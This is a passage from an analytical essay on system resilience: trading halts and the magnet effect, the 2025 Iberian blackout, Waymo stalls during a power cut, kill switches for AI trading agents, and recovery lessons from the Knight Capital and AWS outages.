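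In finance, calm can lead people to hold smaller reserves. The economist Hyman Minsky summarised the idea as "stability is destabilising". Macroresilience's blog post *The Euro and the Resilience-Stability Tradeoff* applies the phrase to the euro and argues that liquid reserves shrink in good times until even a small shock exhausts them.

The leveraged fund from the earlier example, which held equity of 10 for every 100 in assets and had to sell 9 after a 1% price fall, shows how this could happen. If a calm decade leads its managers to hold equity of only 5, they must sell 19 after the same fall. At the lower price impact in that example, the loop gain rises from 0.45 to 0.95. A fixed cap on leverage would prevent this, so calm does not inevitably produce fragility. The euro's troubles had many possible causes, so they are weak evidence of the effect's strength.

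Resistance reduces harm when nothing builds up and nobody takes more risk. Mistyped orders, for example, don't accumulate when a system refuses them. But genuine requests do accumulate when a system delays them. If a service limited to 100 requests a second receives 110 a second for ten minutes, 6,000 requests are left waiting. If new requests then drop to 90 a second, clearing the backlog takes another ten minutes. By then some users will have left, so the service should discard their requests instead of spending capacity on them.

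### Signs of too little resistance or the wrong kind

Too little resistance usually shows up in small events: one machine's routine errors keep affecting others, reserves run out on busy but normal days, or disturbances take longer to die away as the number of machines grows.

The wrong kind of resistance is harder to notice because the number of incidents may fall. If a service goes from 12 incidents a year with losses of 10 each to three with losses of 60 each, its yearly losses rise from 120 to 180. A single bad year could be chance, so operators should check whether backlogs, debt or overdue maintenance are growing. Other warning signs are backups that fail together with the originals, limits that mostly block harmless actions, managers who cut reserves after every quiet year and, for a program that learns from experience, a training record with no bad days.

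## Stopping the system: trading halts, kill switches and automatic shutdown

When limits, spare capacity and damping fail to contain a disturbance, a designer can still stop the machines that are spreading it. This step falls between resistance and recovery. It breaks the feedback loop, which continues only while the machines react to one another, and gives people time to act, but it does not repair any damage.

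A trading halt alone changes little for the leveraged fund in the earlier example. After a 1% price fall, the fund has to sell 9 units of assets to return to its leverage target. If the exchange halts trading for 15 minutes, the fund still has the same debt and still has to sell 9 units. The halt helps only if buyers arrive in the meantime; otherwise, the price starts falling again when trading resumes. If enough buyers arrive, each unit sold might lower the price by 0.05% instead of 0.1%, which cuts the loop gain from 0.9 to 0.45.

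The stop may be a circuit breaker, like the one that paused E-mini trading in the Flash Crash, or a kill switch, which shuts off a system or a participant by hand or automatically.

### Choices in the design of a stop

The designer of an automatic stop has to choose what quantity triggers it and at what level. A bank might stop any trading program whose loss for the day exceeds three standard deviations of its usual daily results. If those results follow a normal distribution, a program crosses that limit by chance about once in 740 trading days. A bank with 200 independent programs would then stop one about every four trading days, and probably more often, because large losses are more common in markets than the normal distribution implies. A higher limit causes fewer false stops but lets real faults run longer.

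How long a trading halt should last depends on who has to act during it. The five-second halt in the Flash Crash gave trading programs time to enter new orders, but a fund manager who has to find out what happened and raise cash needs minutes or hours. A halt that long also delays anyone who urgently needs to sell.

Stopping only part of a system leaves the healthy parts running, but activity can shift to them from the part that was stopped. In a 1994 model by the financial economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, when the main market halts, traders move to a smaller one, where prices then vary more. Stopping the whole system prevents this but requires someone with authority over every participant. Exchanges and their regulators have that authority in financial markets, but nobody has it over all sides in a war.

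Automatic rules can stop trading at once, but without determining why a price has fallen. A person can investigate the cause first, but may take too long or hesitate to order a costly stop. Restarting also needs a rule, because if every program resumes at the same moment with the same instructions, the stop only postpones the problem. Exchanges usually reopen with an auction. Before a faulty program restarts, someone has to confirm that the fault is gone.

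### The American price bands

The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the rules that followed the Flash Crash. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of trading halts for individual stocks. On 31 May 2012 it approved price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, and changed the rules for halting the whole market.

The bands lie a set percentage above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the percentage is 5% for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10% for most others above that price. A large company's share with an average price of $40 can therefore trade only between $38 and $42. If sellers' lowest asking price drops to $38, trading pauses for five minutes unless buyers take up those offers or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds. Because the bands move with the average, they stop sudden falls but not slow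 ones, so a share could lose 20% over an afternoon without a pause.

The market-wide rule applies to slow falls as well as sudden ones because it compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

### Halts in the wrong places: 24 August 2015

Share prices fell sharply on the morning of 24 August 2015. Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the SPY fund was more than 5% below its previous close and the E-mini future had dropped to its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds like SPY. The affected products averaged more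 than three halts each, but 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. But if a fund holds ten stocks and five of them haven't started trading, an arbitrageur can't sell those five and doesn't know what they are worth, so buying the fund becomes risky. InvestmentNews reports that nearly half of the securities in these funds did not start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening because of safeguards against catastrophic selling. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

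Stopping trading in the shares may therefore have made the funds' prices more volatile. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, even though every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time.

Price bands can also slow a recovery. If a fund worth $100 reopens at $70 with 10% bands, buyers can push it only to $77 before trading pauses again. If it reopens at $77, the next pauses come at $84.70 and about $93, so getting back to $100 takes three pauses totaling at least 15 minutes.

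The calculation of the bands was another weakness. According to Global X, a fund manager, basing them on the midpoint between the opening buying and selling prices could distort them. When few orders are waiting, a fund worth $98 might have a best bid of $60 and a best offer of $100, which puts the midpoint at $80. Later rules changed the calculation, removed the periods when securities could trade without bands and standardised how exchanges reopen trading after a halt.

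### Whether a halt attracts the price

A halt may also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who expect one have a reason to sell first, so that they aren't stuck with shares they can't sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience made the magnet effect famous. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused the stock market for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed it for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading, and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the next day and partly blamed the magnet effect.

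The United States had a similar day on 27 October 1997, under older rules that based trading halts on how many points the Dow Jones index had fallen. Its experience in March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, was different.

| Market and date | First halt | Next threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 350 points (about 4.5%), for 30 minutes | 550 points (about 7.1%), which ended the day | Second threshold reached within half an hour of reopening |
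| China, 4 and 7 January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, which ended the day | Second threshold reached within minutes of reopening, on both days |
| US, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | Second threshold never reached |

The American halts of 2020 did not reverse the fall. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on 16 March it ended about 12% down. That doesn't necessarily mean the halts failed, because investors had good reason to think a pandemic had made companies worth less.

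The distance between the thresholds explains part of the difference, even if nobody rushes to sell. Suppose an index moves at random after reopening, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over the rest of the day. The chance that it falls a given distance at some point is about twice the chance that it ends the day at least that far down. The chance of falling through the gap between thresholds is therefore about 50% for China's gap of 2 points and about 5% for the American gap of 6.

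The speed of the fall is harder to explain by chance. On 7 January the Chinese index fell the remaining 2 points within about three minutes of reopening, while the random index would typically move only about 0.3 points in that time. This fits a rush to sell before the market closed, but also selling that had built up during the pause.

Theory mostly supports the magnet effect. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders bring their trades forward when the price is close to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which investors trade to share risk. The possibility of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, so they reach the threshold more often than they would without the rule.

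Evidence is mixed on the magnet effect, in which prices accelerate towards a trading limit as they approach it. In 2003 Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay studied five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a panic. In 2007 Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange.

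The consequences of reaching a price limit may explain the difference. In Taiwan, a share could not trade beyond its limit for the rest of the day, while in Spain reaching a limit led to a short auction. Neither study tested this explanation, because each covered only one exchange.

A working group set up by the American exchanges reviewed the halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges run the halts, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Three of the four halts also came within ten minutes of the opening, which left little time to observe whether traders were rushing to trade before a halt. The evidence is too thin to show how strong this rush is in a market-wide fall. It does support a short first pause and a wide gap before the next threshold, since both reduce the harm to traders caught in a halt.

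### The Iberian blackout: disconnections that raised the voltage

An exchange stops all its traders together, but when machines shut down one at a time to protect themselves, each shutdown changes the conditions for those still running. A chain of such shutdowns blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's worst power failure in more than two decades and the first caused by excessive voltage.

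Generators have protective switches that disconnect them when the voltage could damage their equipment. But many generators also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb 10 at half output and none after it disconnected.

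Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how this became a cascade. Grid operators had damped two oscillations in the half hour before the collapse by measures such as reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32 p.m. large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several regions within the next two seconds.

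Each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The alternating-current lines to France tripped at 12:33:21, the last link was lost three seconds later, and more than 50 million people lost power.

Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the margin was at most 5 kV. Some generators had set their switches to disconnect them below the required limit, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

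The margin matters because it determines whether one disconnection triggers the next. If plants have voltage limits spaced 1 kV apart and the voltage reaches the lowest limit, only one plant trips when each disconnection adds 0.5 kV, but all of them trip when each adds 1.5 kV.

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 operators had connected about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had to switch in the rest by hand and had no time to do so. The automatic defences also failed, although they worked as designed. They disconnect customers when too little generation causes the grid's frequency to drop. The danger here was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further by reducing the load on power lines.

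The panel that investigated the blackout in Spain and Portugal found no single cause. Its simulations suggest that more reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia from heavy spinning generators would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, so its leaders had less reason to excuse the Spanish operator. Missing data is a larger weakness because it prevented the panel from determining why some generators disconnected, according to pv magazine.

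The panel recommends keeping the protective switches but adjusting their settings to suit the grid. It also recommends that generators respond to voltage. A plant that absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises corrects the disturbance, whereas one that keeps its reactive power in fixed proportion to its real power can amplify it. The panel's other recommendations are to automate the shunt reactors, make small solar installations stay connected through brief high voltages, and investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days.

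A power grid is much harder to restart after a blackout than a halted market, which can reopen with an auction. After Spain's blackout, several attempts to restore regions from their own power stations failed, and those regions had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

### Driverless cars waiting for an answer

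When a driverless car cannot determine whether it is safe to proceed, waiting can usually protect its passengers but may block other traffic. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and that they sometimes also request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go and wait for the answer.

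The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more while recorded as unable to proceed without help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and that congestion or other drivers caused some of them. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

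SFCTA also lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a high success rate does not make up for a failure that delays an ambulance.

Delays like this occur when requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. A staff large enough for unrelated faults can be far too small when one event leaves cars across the whole fleet needing help. The city's supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote operators to cars, but the company declined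 to disclose it, so outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity it had.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there make fewer requests, and an alarm alerts staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Reducing the number of checks should prevent some blocked junctions, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

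To suspend the service, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then called them back to its depots in waves. Unlike a car that stops on its own to wait, a car following these instructions has to keep driving for a while after the order to stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake. A car should therefore be able to get somewhere harmless without first getting permission over the network.

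### Kill switches for AI agents in finance

Regulators now face similar questions about AI agents that trade or make payments. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record the views of members from banks, technology companies and universities, rather than the Bank's policy. Members thought agents might shorten the time for decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers would be hard to use. They also said failures could be correlated within and between firms even where the underlying AI models differ, in which case switching off one faulty model would not be enough.

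Some members questioned whether a kill switch could itself cause damage, for example if shutting off a system also impeded payments across the financial system. This objection is serious when one program does several jobs or when other systems depend on it.

Even a program that only trades can be dangerous to stop halfway. If an agent has bought $10 million of shares and someone cuts it off before it can sell futures as a hedge, a 5% fall in the market costs the firm $500,000. A better switch would block new positions but let staff or a simpler program complete hedges and pay what the firm owes. Such a switch takes longer to build and test than one that cuts all power, and the functions it leaves running could also be faulty.

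In June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, asked in *Agents of change* whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank's work on simulated markets rather than as a proposal. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action by an agent, which suggests that at least some stops would have to be automatic.

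A switch also needs a signal to trigger it. The Bank of England's June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) distinguish trouble that spreads within minutes of an outage from correlated errors that build up gradually across firms. An automatic stop could respond to an outage but might miss the gradual errors, which may become visible only when someone compares several firms.

One group of members proposed that firms work out in advance which kinds of failure could occur, which signals would reveal each, the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and which controls would contain it. Another suggestion was that agents that drive the behaviour of many customers need stronger controls, including kill switches.

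In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog that gives only his own view, Denton argues that withdrawing an agent's access to payment networks could stop most of what it does, and that access can be restored later. An agent spread across several cloud services may have no single off switch, he argues, but it needs money to act on a large scale. He suggests registering the accounts that agents control, capping their spending and preparing powers to cut them off in high-risk situations. Agents might turn to cryptocurrency, but he expects most would still need to exchange it for ordinary money, which regulated firms can monitor.

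Denton's idea can be reconciled with the consortium members' objection only if a bank can separate an agent's payments from everyone else's. The bank can block an agent's own registered account without affecting other customers, but if the agent works inside the bank's main payment system, the only available switch may also stop wages and shop payments. Separate accounts don't solve the problem when the agent's own payments are essential. If an agent pays a supermarket's suppliers, blocking its account stops the correct payments along with the faulty one, so the supermarket needs another way to pay its suppliers before anyone uses the switch.

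## Building systems that recover

When a bank blocks the agent that pays a supermarket's suppliers, the faulty payments stop, but the supermarket still has to correct them and resume paying its bills. In *Vision Paper*, Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) use the term "resilience by reaction" for recovering from a failure while the system is running. They note that designers can build in this ability, and most of what recovery needs does have to exist before anything fails.

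Suppose the agent has paid some invoices twice since this morning. The table gives the steps of recovery in order.

| Step | What the supermarket does | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that payments exceed invoices | Separate records of both, and an alarm that somebody reads |
| Contain | Has the agent's account blocked | An account that only the agent uses, and a person with authority to block it |
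| Shed load | Postpones bills that aren't urgent | A ranking of payments by urgency |
| Fall back | Has clerks pay fresh-food suppliers by hand | Clerks who still know how, with access to the bank |
| Restore | Corrects the ledger and reverses the duplicates | A tested backup, a log of later changes, and payments that the bank can reverse |
| Restart | Lets the agent pay ten suppliers, then a hundred, then all | A way to limit the agent, and spare capacity for the backlog |
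| Learn | Works out what else could fail for the same reason | A record of the incident, and staff who can admit mistakes without punishment |

Shedding load comes before the fallback because the simpler mode usually has less capacity. Dropping less important functions so that the essential ones continue is called graceful degradation. If an agent pays 2,000 invoices a day and the clerks who take over can manage 200, somebody has to decide which 1,800 will wait each day. After three days, 5,400 invoices are waiting. If the agent then resumes and can pay at most 2,500 a day, it has only 500 a day to spare for the backlog, which takes about 11 days to clear.

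Restoring a backup can introduce new errors. If staff reload last night's ledger, it won't include this morning's payments, although the suppliers already have the money. The agent then sees those invoices listed as unpaid and pays them again. Staff therefore also need the log of payments made since the backup.

### Knight Capital's attempt to undo the damage

The American trading firm Knight Capital made a similar mistake with software on 1 August 2012. In about 45 minutes, it made accidental trades that lost it more than $460 million. Its attempt to recover went wrong from the first step, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

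The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code for it. The code was meant for eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician had copied it to only seven. The eighth still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers therefore processed marked orders correctly, but any marked order that reached the eighth started Power Peg.

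Power Peg originally stopped once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest the rest of Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders, however many shares it had already traded. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight could have detected the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, lagged in heavy trading and couldn't stop orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares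 were coming from.

Containment failed because staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the servers kept trading. If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting after five minutes would have saved around $400 million. An automatic pre-trade limit could have blocked orders without a human decision.

The team reasonably guessed that the new code was at fault, since the trouble began on its first day, and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. But those servers also still contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the marker, so more orders set it off. The old software had presumably been harmless the day before only because no orders had carried the marker yet. A known good state therefore has to be safe for the inputs that will arrive after the restart. Knight also needed to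 refuse the marked orders, or else disconnect all eight servers.

Knight had also missed a chance to learn from an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". Such criticism is easier with hindsight, though Knight could have found the emails and the missing limits beforehand. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC press release (2013).

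### Overloads that outlast their cause

Disconnecting the faulty servers would have ended Knight's accidental trading, but removing the trigger isn't enough to end a metastable failure, because the overload keeps itself going. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term for computer services in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his engineering blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

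Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. Each user's program waits one second for an answer and retries once if none comes. A maintenance job then slows the server for a minute, and a queue forms. Once the wait exceeds a second, every request times out and every program tries again, so the load doubles to 160. When the maintenance job ends, the server can handle 100 requests a second again, but 160 are arriving, so the queue keeps growing. The server is now fully occupied with requests that the users' programs have given up on, so it looks broken to users even though nothing in it needs repair.

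Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a condition under which a service is certain to recover once the trigger has gone:

*L* < *C*/(*w*_L × *w*_C)

Here *L* is the normal load and *C* the normal capacity. The feedback can multiply the load by at most *w*_L and divide the capacity by at most *w*_C. In the example, *w*_L is 2 because programs can retry each request once, and *w*_C is 1 because the server regains its full speed. The safe load is therefore 100/2 = 50. If programs can retry twice, it drops to 33, and if they can retry without limit, no load is safe.

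The formula also shows how much load to shed. If a server can handle 100 requests a second, letting in 60 new ones still overloads it, because retries bring the total to 120. Letting in 40 produces at most 80, so the queue shrinks by at least 20 a second. If the queue has been growing by 60 a second for ten minutes, it can take half an hour to clear. As with the earlier backlog, the operator should discard requests from users who have left, by now nearly the whole queue. Once answers arrive in time again, the retries stop, and the operator can raise the limit in steps back to 80.

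A server can do this for itself by refusing requests it can't answer in time. Suppose it has discarded the old queue, refusing takes almost no work, and each program retries once, a second after a failed first attempt. In the first second 160 requests arrive, and the server answers 100 and refuses 60. Half of those refused are first attempts, which programs retry, so 110 requests arrive in the next second. The server refuses ten, about seven of them first attempts. In the third second 87 arrive, and the server answers them all. Only about 33 requests have failed for good.

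Spacing out the retries can prevent this loop. If the server stops for ten seconds, 800 requests fail. If each program waits a random time of up to a minute before trying again, the retries arrive at about 13 a second, bringing the total load to 93 a second, which the server can handle. The server has room for 20 retries a second on top of its normal load, so this spacing is enough for stoppages of up to 15 seconds. After a stoppage of a minute or more, retries arrive at 80 a second even when spaced out, so the server must still be able to shed load.

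Huang and colleagues describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, from Google to small companies. They found all but one by searching hundreds of public incident reports, and studied the other from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers directly reduced the load in over 55%. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one lasted more than three days. In one incident, a database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered without help once the trigger had gone, as the formula predicts. Companies mostly publish reports on severe failures, and the researchers often had to judge from sparse descriptions, so the study is weak evidence of how common these failures are overall.

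Metastable failures are hard to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models, simulations and imitations of real services to find the conditions under which a service is vulnerable. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple example, so it is unclear how well it would work on a service with thousands of connected parts.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

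Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a very large overload of this kind on 20 October 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of websites and apps failed or slowed down. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the company's account of what happened in its Northern Virginia region. All times below are Pacific.

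The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. on the 19th with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS runs three copies of the software that updates DynamoDB's entries, so that updates continue if one fails. That night one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but before it wrote the list, another copy put an even newer one in place. The slow copy overwrote that list with its own, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB without any addresses. The automation could not repair the entries, so engineers had to do it by hand. They found the cause by 12:38 a.m. but had to repair some of AWS's internal tools before they could go further. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

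EC2, which rents out virtual servers, didn't work normally until 1:50 p.m. More than 11 of its 14 hours of disruption came after engineers had fixed the original fault. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones.

EC2's management software has to hold a lease on each physical machine, a kind of registration that it confirms every few minutes. Without a lease, a machine can't accept a new virtual server. The confirmations depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours by the time DynamoDB recovered. The software then tried to renew so many leases across the region that attempts expired before they could finish, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure.

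A gradual restart helps keep renewal attempts from expiring in the queue. Suppose the software can renew 100 leases a minute and an attempt expires after five minutes. If 3,000 attempts are made at once, most will expire before the software reaches them. In successive batches of 300, each batch takes three minutes, and all 3,000 leases are renewed within half an hour.

AWS had no established procedure for the collapse. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management computers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease. But the delay had created a backlog in the system that connects new virtual servers to the network, and that system did not return to normal until 10:36. Engineers began to relax the limits on customers' requests at 11:23 and removed the last of them by 1:50 p.m.

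An automatic safeguard in AWS's load balancers caused further trouble. Load balancers spread traffic over many servers, and AWS's regularly test equipment and stop using whatever fails. That morning the testing system put new virtual servers into service before their network connections worked, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its tests. The extra work slowed the testing system, and the load balancers automatically took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

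Other services show what degrading gracefully requires. AWS held back background jobs in Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, to prioritize requests that someone was waiting on. AWS's customer support site switched to another region, but a system that supplied account details sent it invalid answers, which locked out legitimate users. The designers had planned for that system failing to answer, but not for it giving invalid answers.

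AWS has since promised to test lease recovery, limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove and restrict incoming work based on queue length. All three changes address recovery more than the original fault. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that the summary did not explain why recovery took so long, and that the news site The Register blamed the departure of staff who knew the systems well. This is only a journalist's explanation, but it is plausible, because engineers without a written procedure have to rely on what they know.

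### Room to adapt when the plan runs out

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge its boundaries. The opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse in performance once events push the system past those boundaries. His example of extensibility is a hospital emergency room that reorganises its work as patient numbers change, even during a mass-casualty event. A backup server, by contrast, handles a type of failure that its designers foresaw.

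Woods recommends watching for saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's ability to respond. This means comparing the remaining capacity with what the next events will need. For example, suppose a hospital ward has 20 beds, gains three patients an hour, and needs two hours to open more beds. Staff must start opening more when 14 are full, because six more patients will arrive before the new beds are ready. If they wait until 18 are full, four patients will have no bed. In another chapter, Woods (2018) adds that the ability to change a plan has to exist before anyone needs it, since procedures and automation can never cover every event.

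He describes three ways adaptive systems break down, and the two cases above fit them fairly well. A system may use up its capacity to respond as problems multiply, as EC2's management software did. Its parts may hinder one another while each does its own job, as the load balancers did when they removed healthy equipment. Or people may stick to an old approach despite evidence against it, as Knight did when it treated its 2011 loss as a problem with one system.

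Automation can also hinder people who are trying to recover a system. Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control*, summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automatic protections sometimes failed, and some counteracted the pilots' attempts to regain control. Pilots played a central part in resolving such problems by changing which automated systems were active. The engineers at AWS did much the same when they turned off the automatic response to failed tests. These cases support giving operators a clear view of what each automatic system is doing and a quick way to switch it off. They don't justify removing the protections, because a study of 18 incidents and accidents can't show how often such protections work unnoticed.

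The theory is less useful for deciding how much room to keep. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, where it is easy to say afterwards that a system that collapsed had too little room and one that survived had enough. A designer can count free beds, idle servers or engineers who aren't already dealing with a problem, but those counts are only a rough guide to how people will handle an event nobody imagined.

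### Whether easy recovery makes people careless

The IRGC's warning about moral hazard applies to engineers who can undo any mistake within a minute, and some operators do run their systems with little margin for failure. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Huang and colleagues say operators choose such arrangements because they are much more efficient. That isn't quite carelessness, and it doesn't show that easy recovery caused the choice.

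Recovery can also hide a problem that is getting worse. If 1% of requests fail at random and each failed request gets one retry, users see only 0.01% fail. If the underlying rate rises to 5%, users still see only 0.25% fail, and a manager who looks at complaints may think nothing is wrong. Operators should count failures both before and after retries.

Woods looks at companies that run large digital services and draws almost the opposite conclusion. Some accept small failures even at busy times, because dealing with them shows staff where the system's limits are and keeps their skills fresh. Reviews that don't assign blame then help staff prepare for the next failure, which will probably be different.

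Quick recovery may also be worthwhile even if it makes people somewhat more careless. If it cuts the cost of a faulty software release from 100 to 5, the company is better off as long as the number of faulty releases rises less than twentyfold. But this holds only if recovery repairs all the damage and the company bears the cost itself. If each fault also leaks a few customers' records, more frequent faults mean more leaks, however quickly the software is restored.

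### What no restart can bring back

Repairing its servers could not undo Knight's losses, which nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight merged with another trading firm the following July. Its accidental trades had also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some investors who traded that morning got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

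A data leak is even harder to recover from. Backups can restore lost records, but they can't erase what other people have already read or copied. A company can issue new passwords and card numbers after a leak, but it has no way to replace a patient's medical history. If a machine kills someone, compensation and a safer design are possible, but the death can't be reversed.

A designer can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible for a while. A bank might hold an agent's large payments for an hour before sending them, and a database might keep deleted records for 30 days. The delay has to be longer than it takes to notice a fault. If staff take anywhere from zero to four hours to notice a wrong payment, with every time equally likely, a one-hour hold stops only a quarter of them. A four-hour hold stops them all, but it also makes suppliers wait four hours for correct payments. A collision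 can't be delayed this way, so a driverless car has to avoid hitting anyone.

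## Choosing between the goals in financial markets

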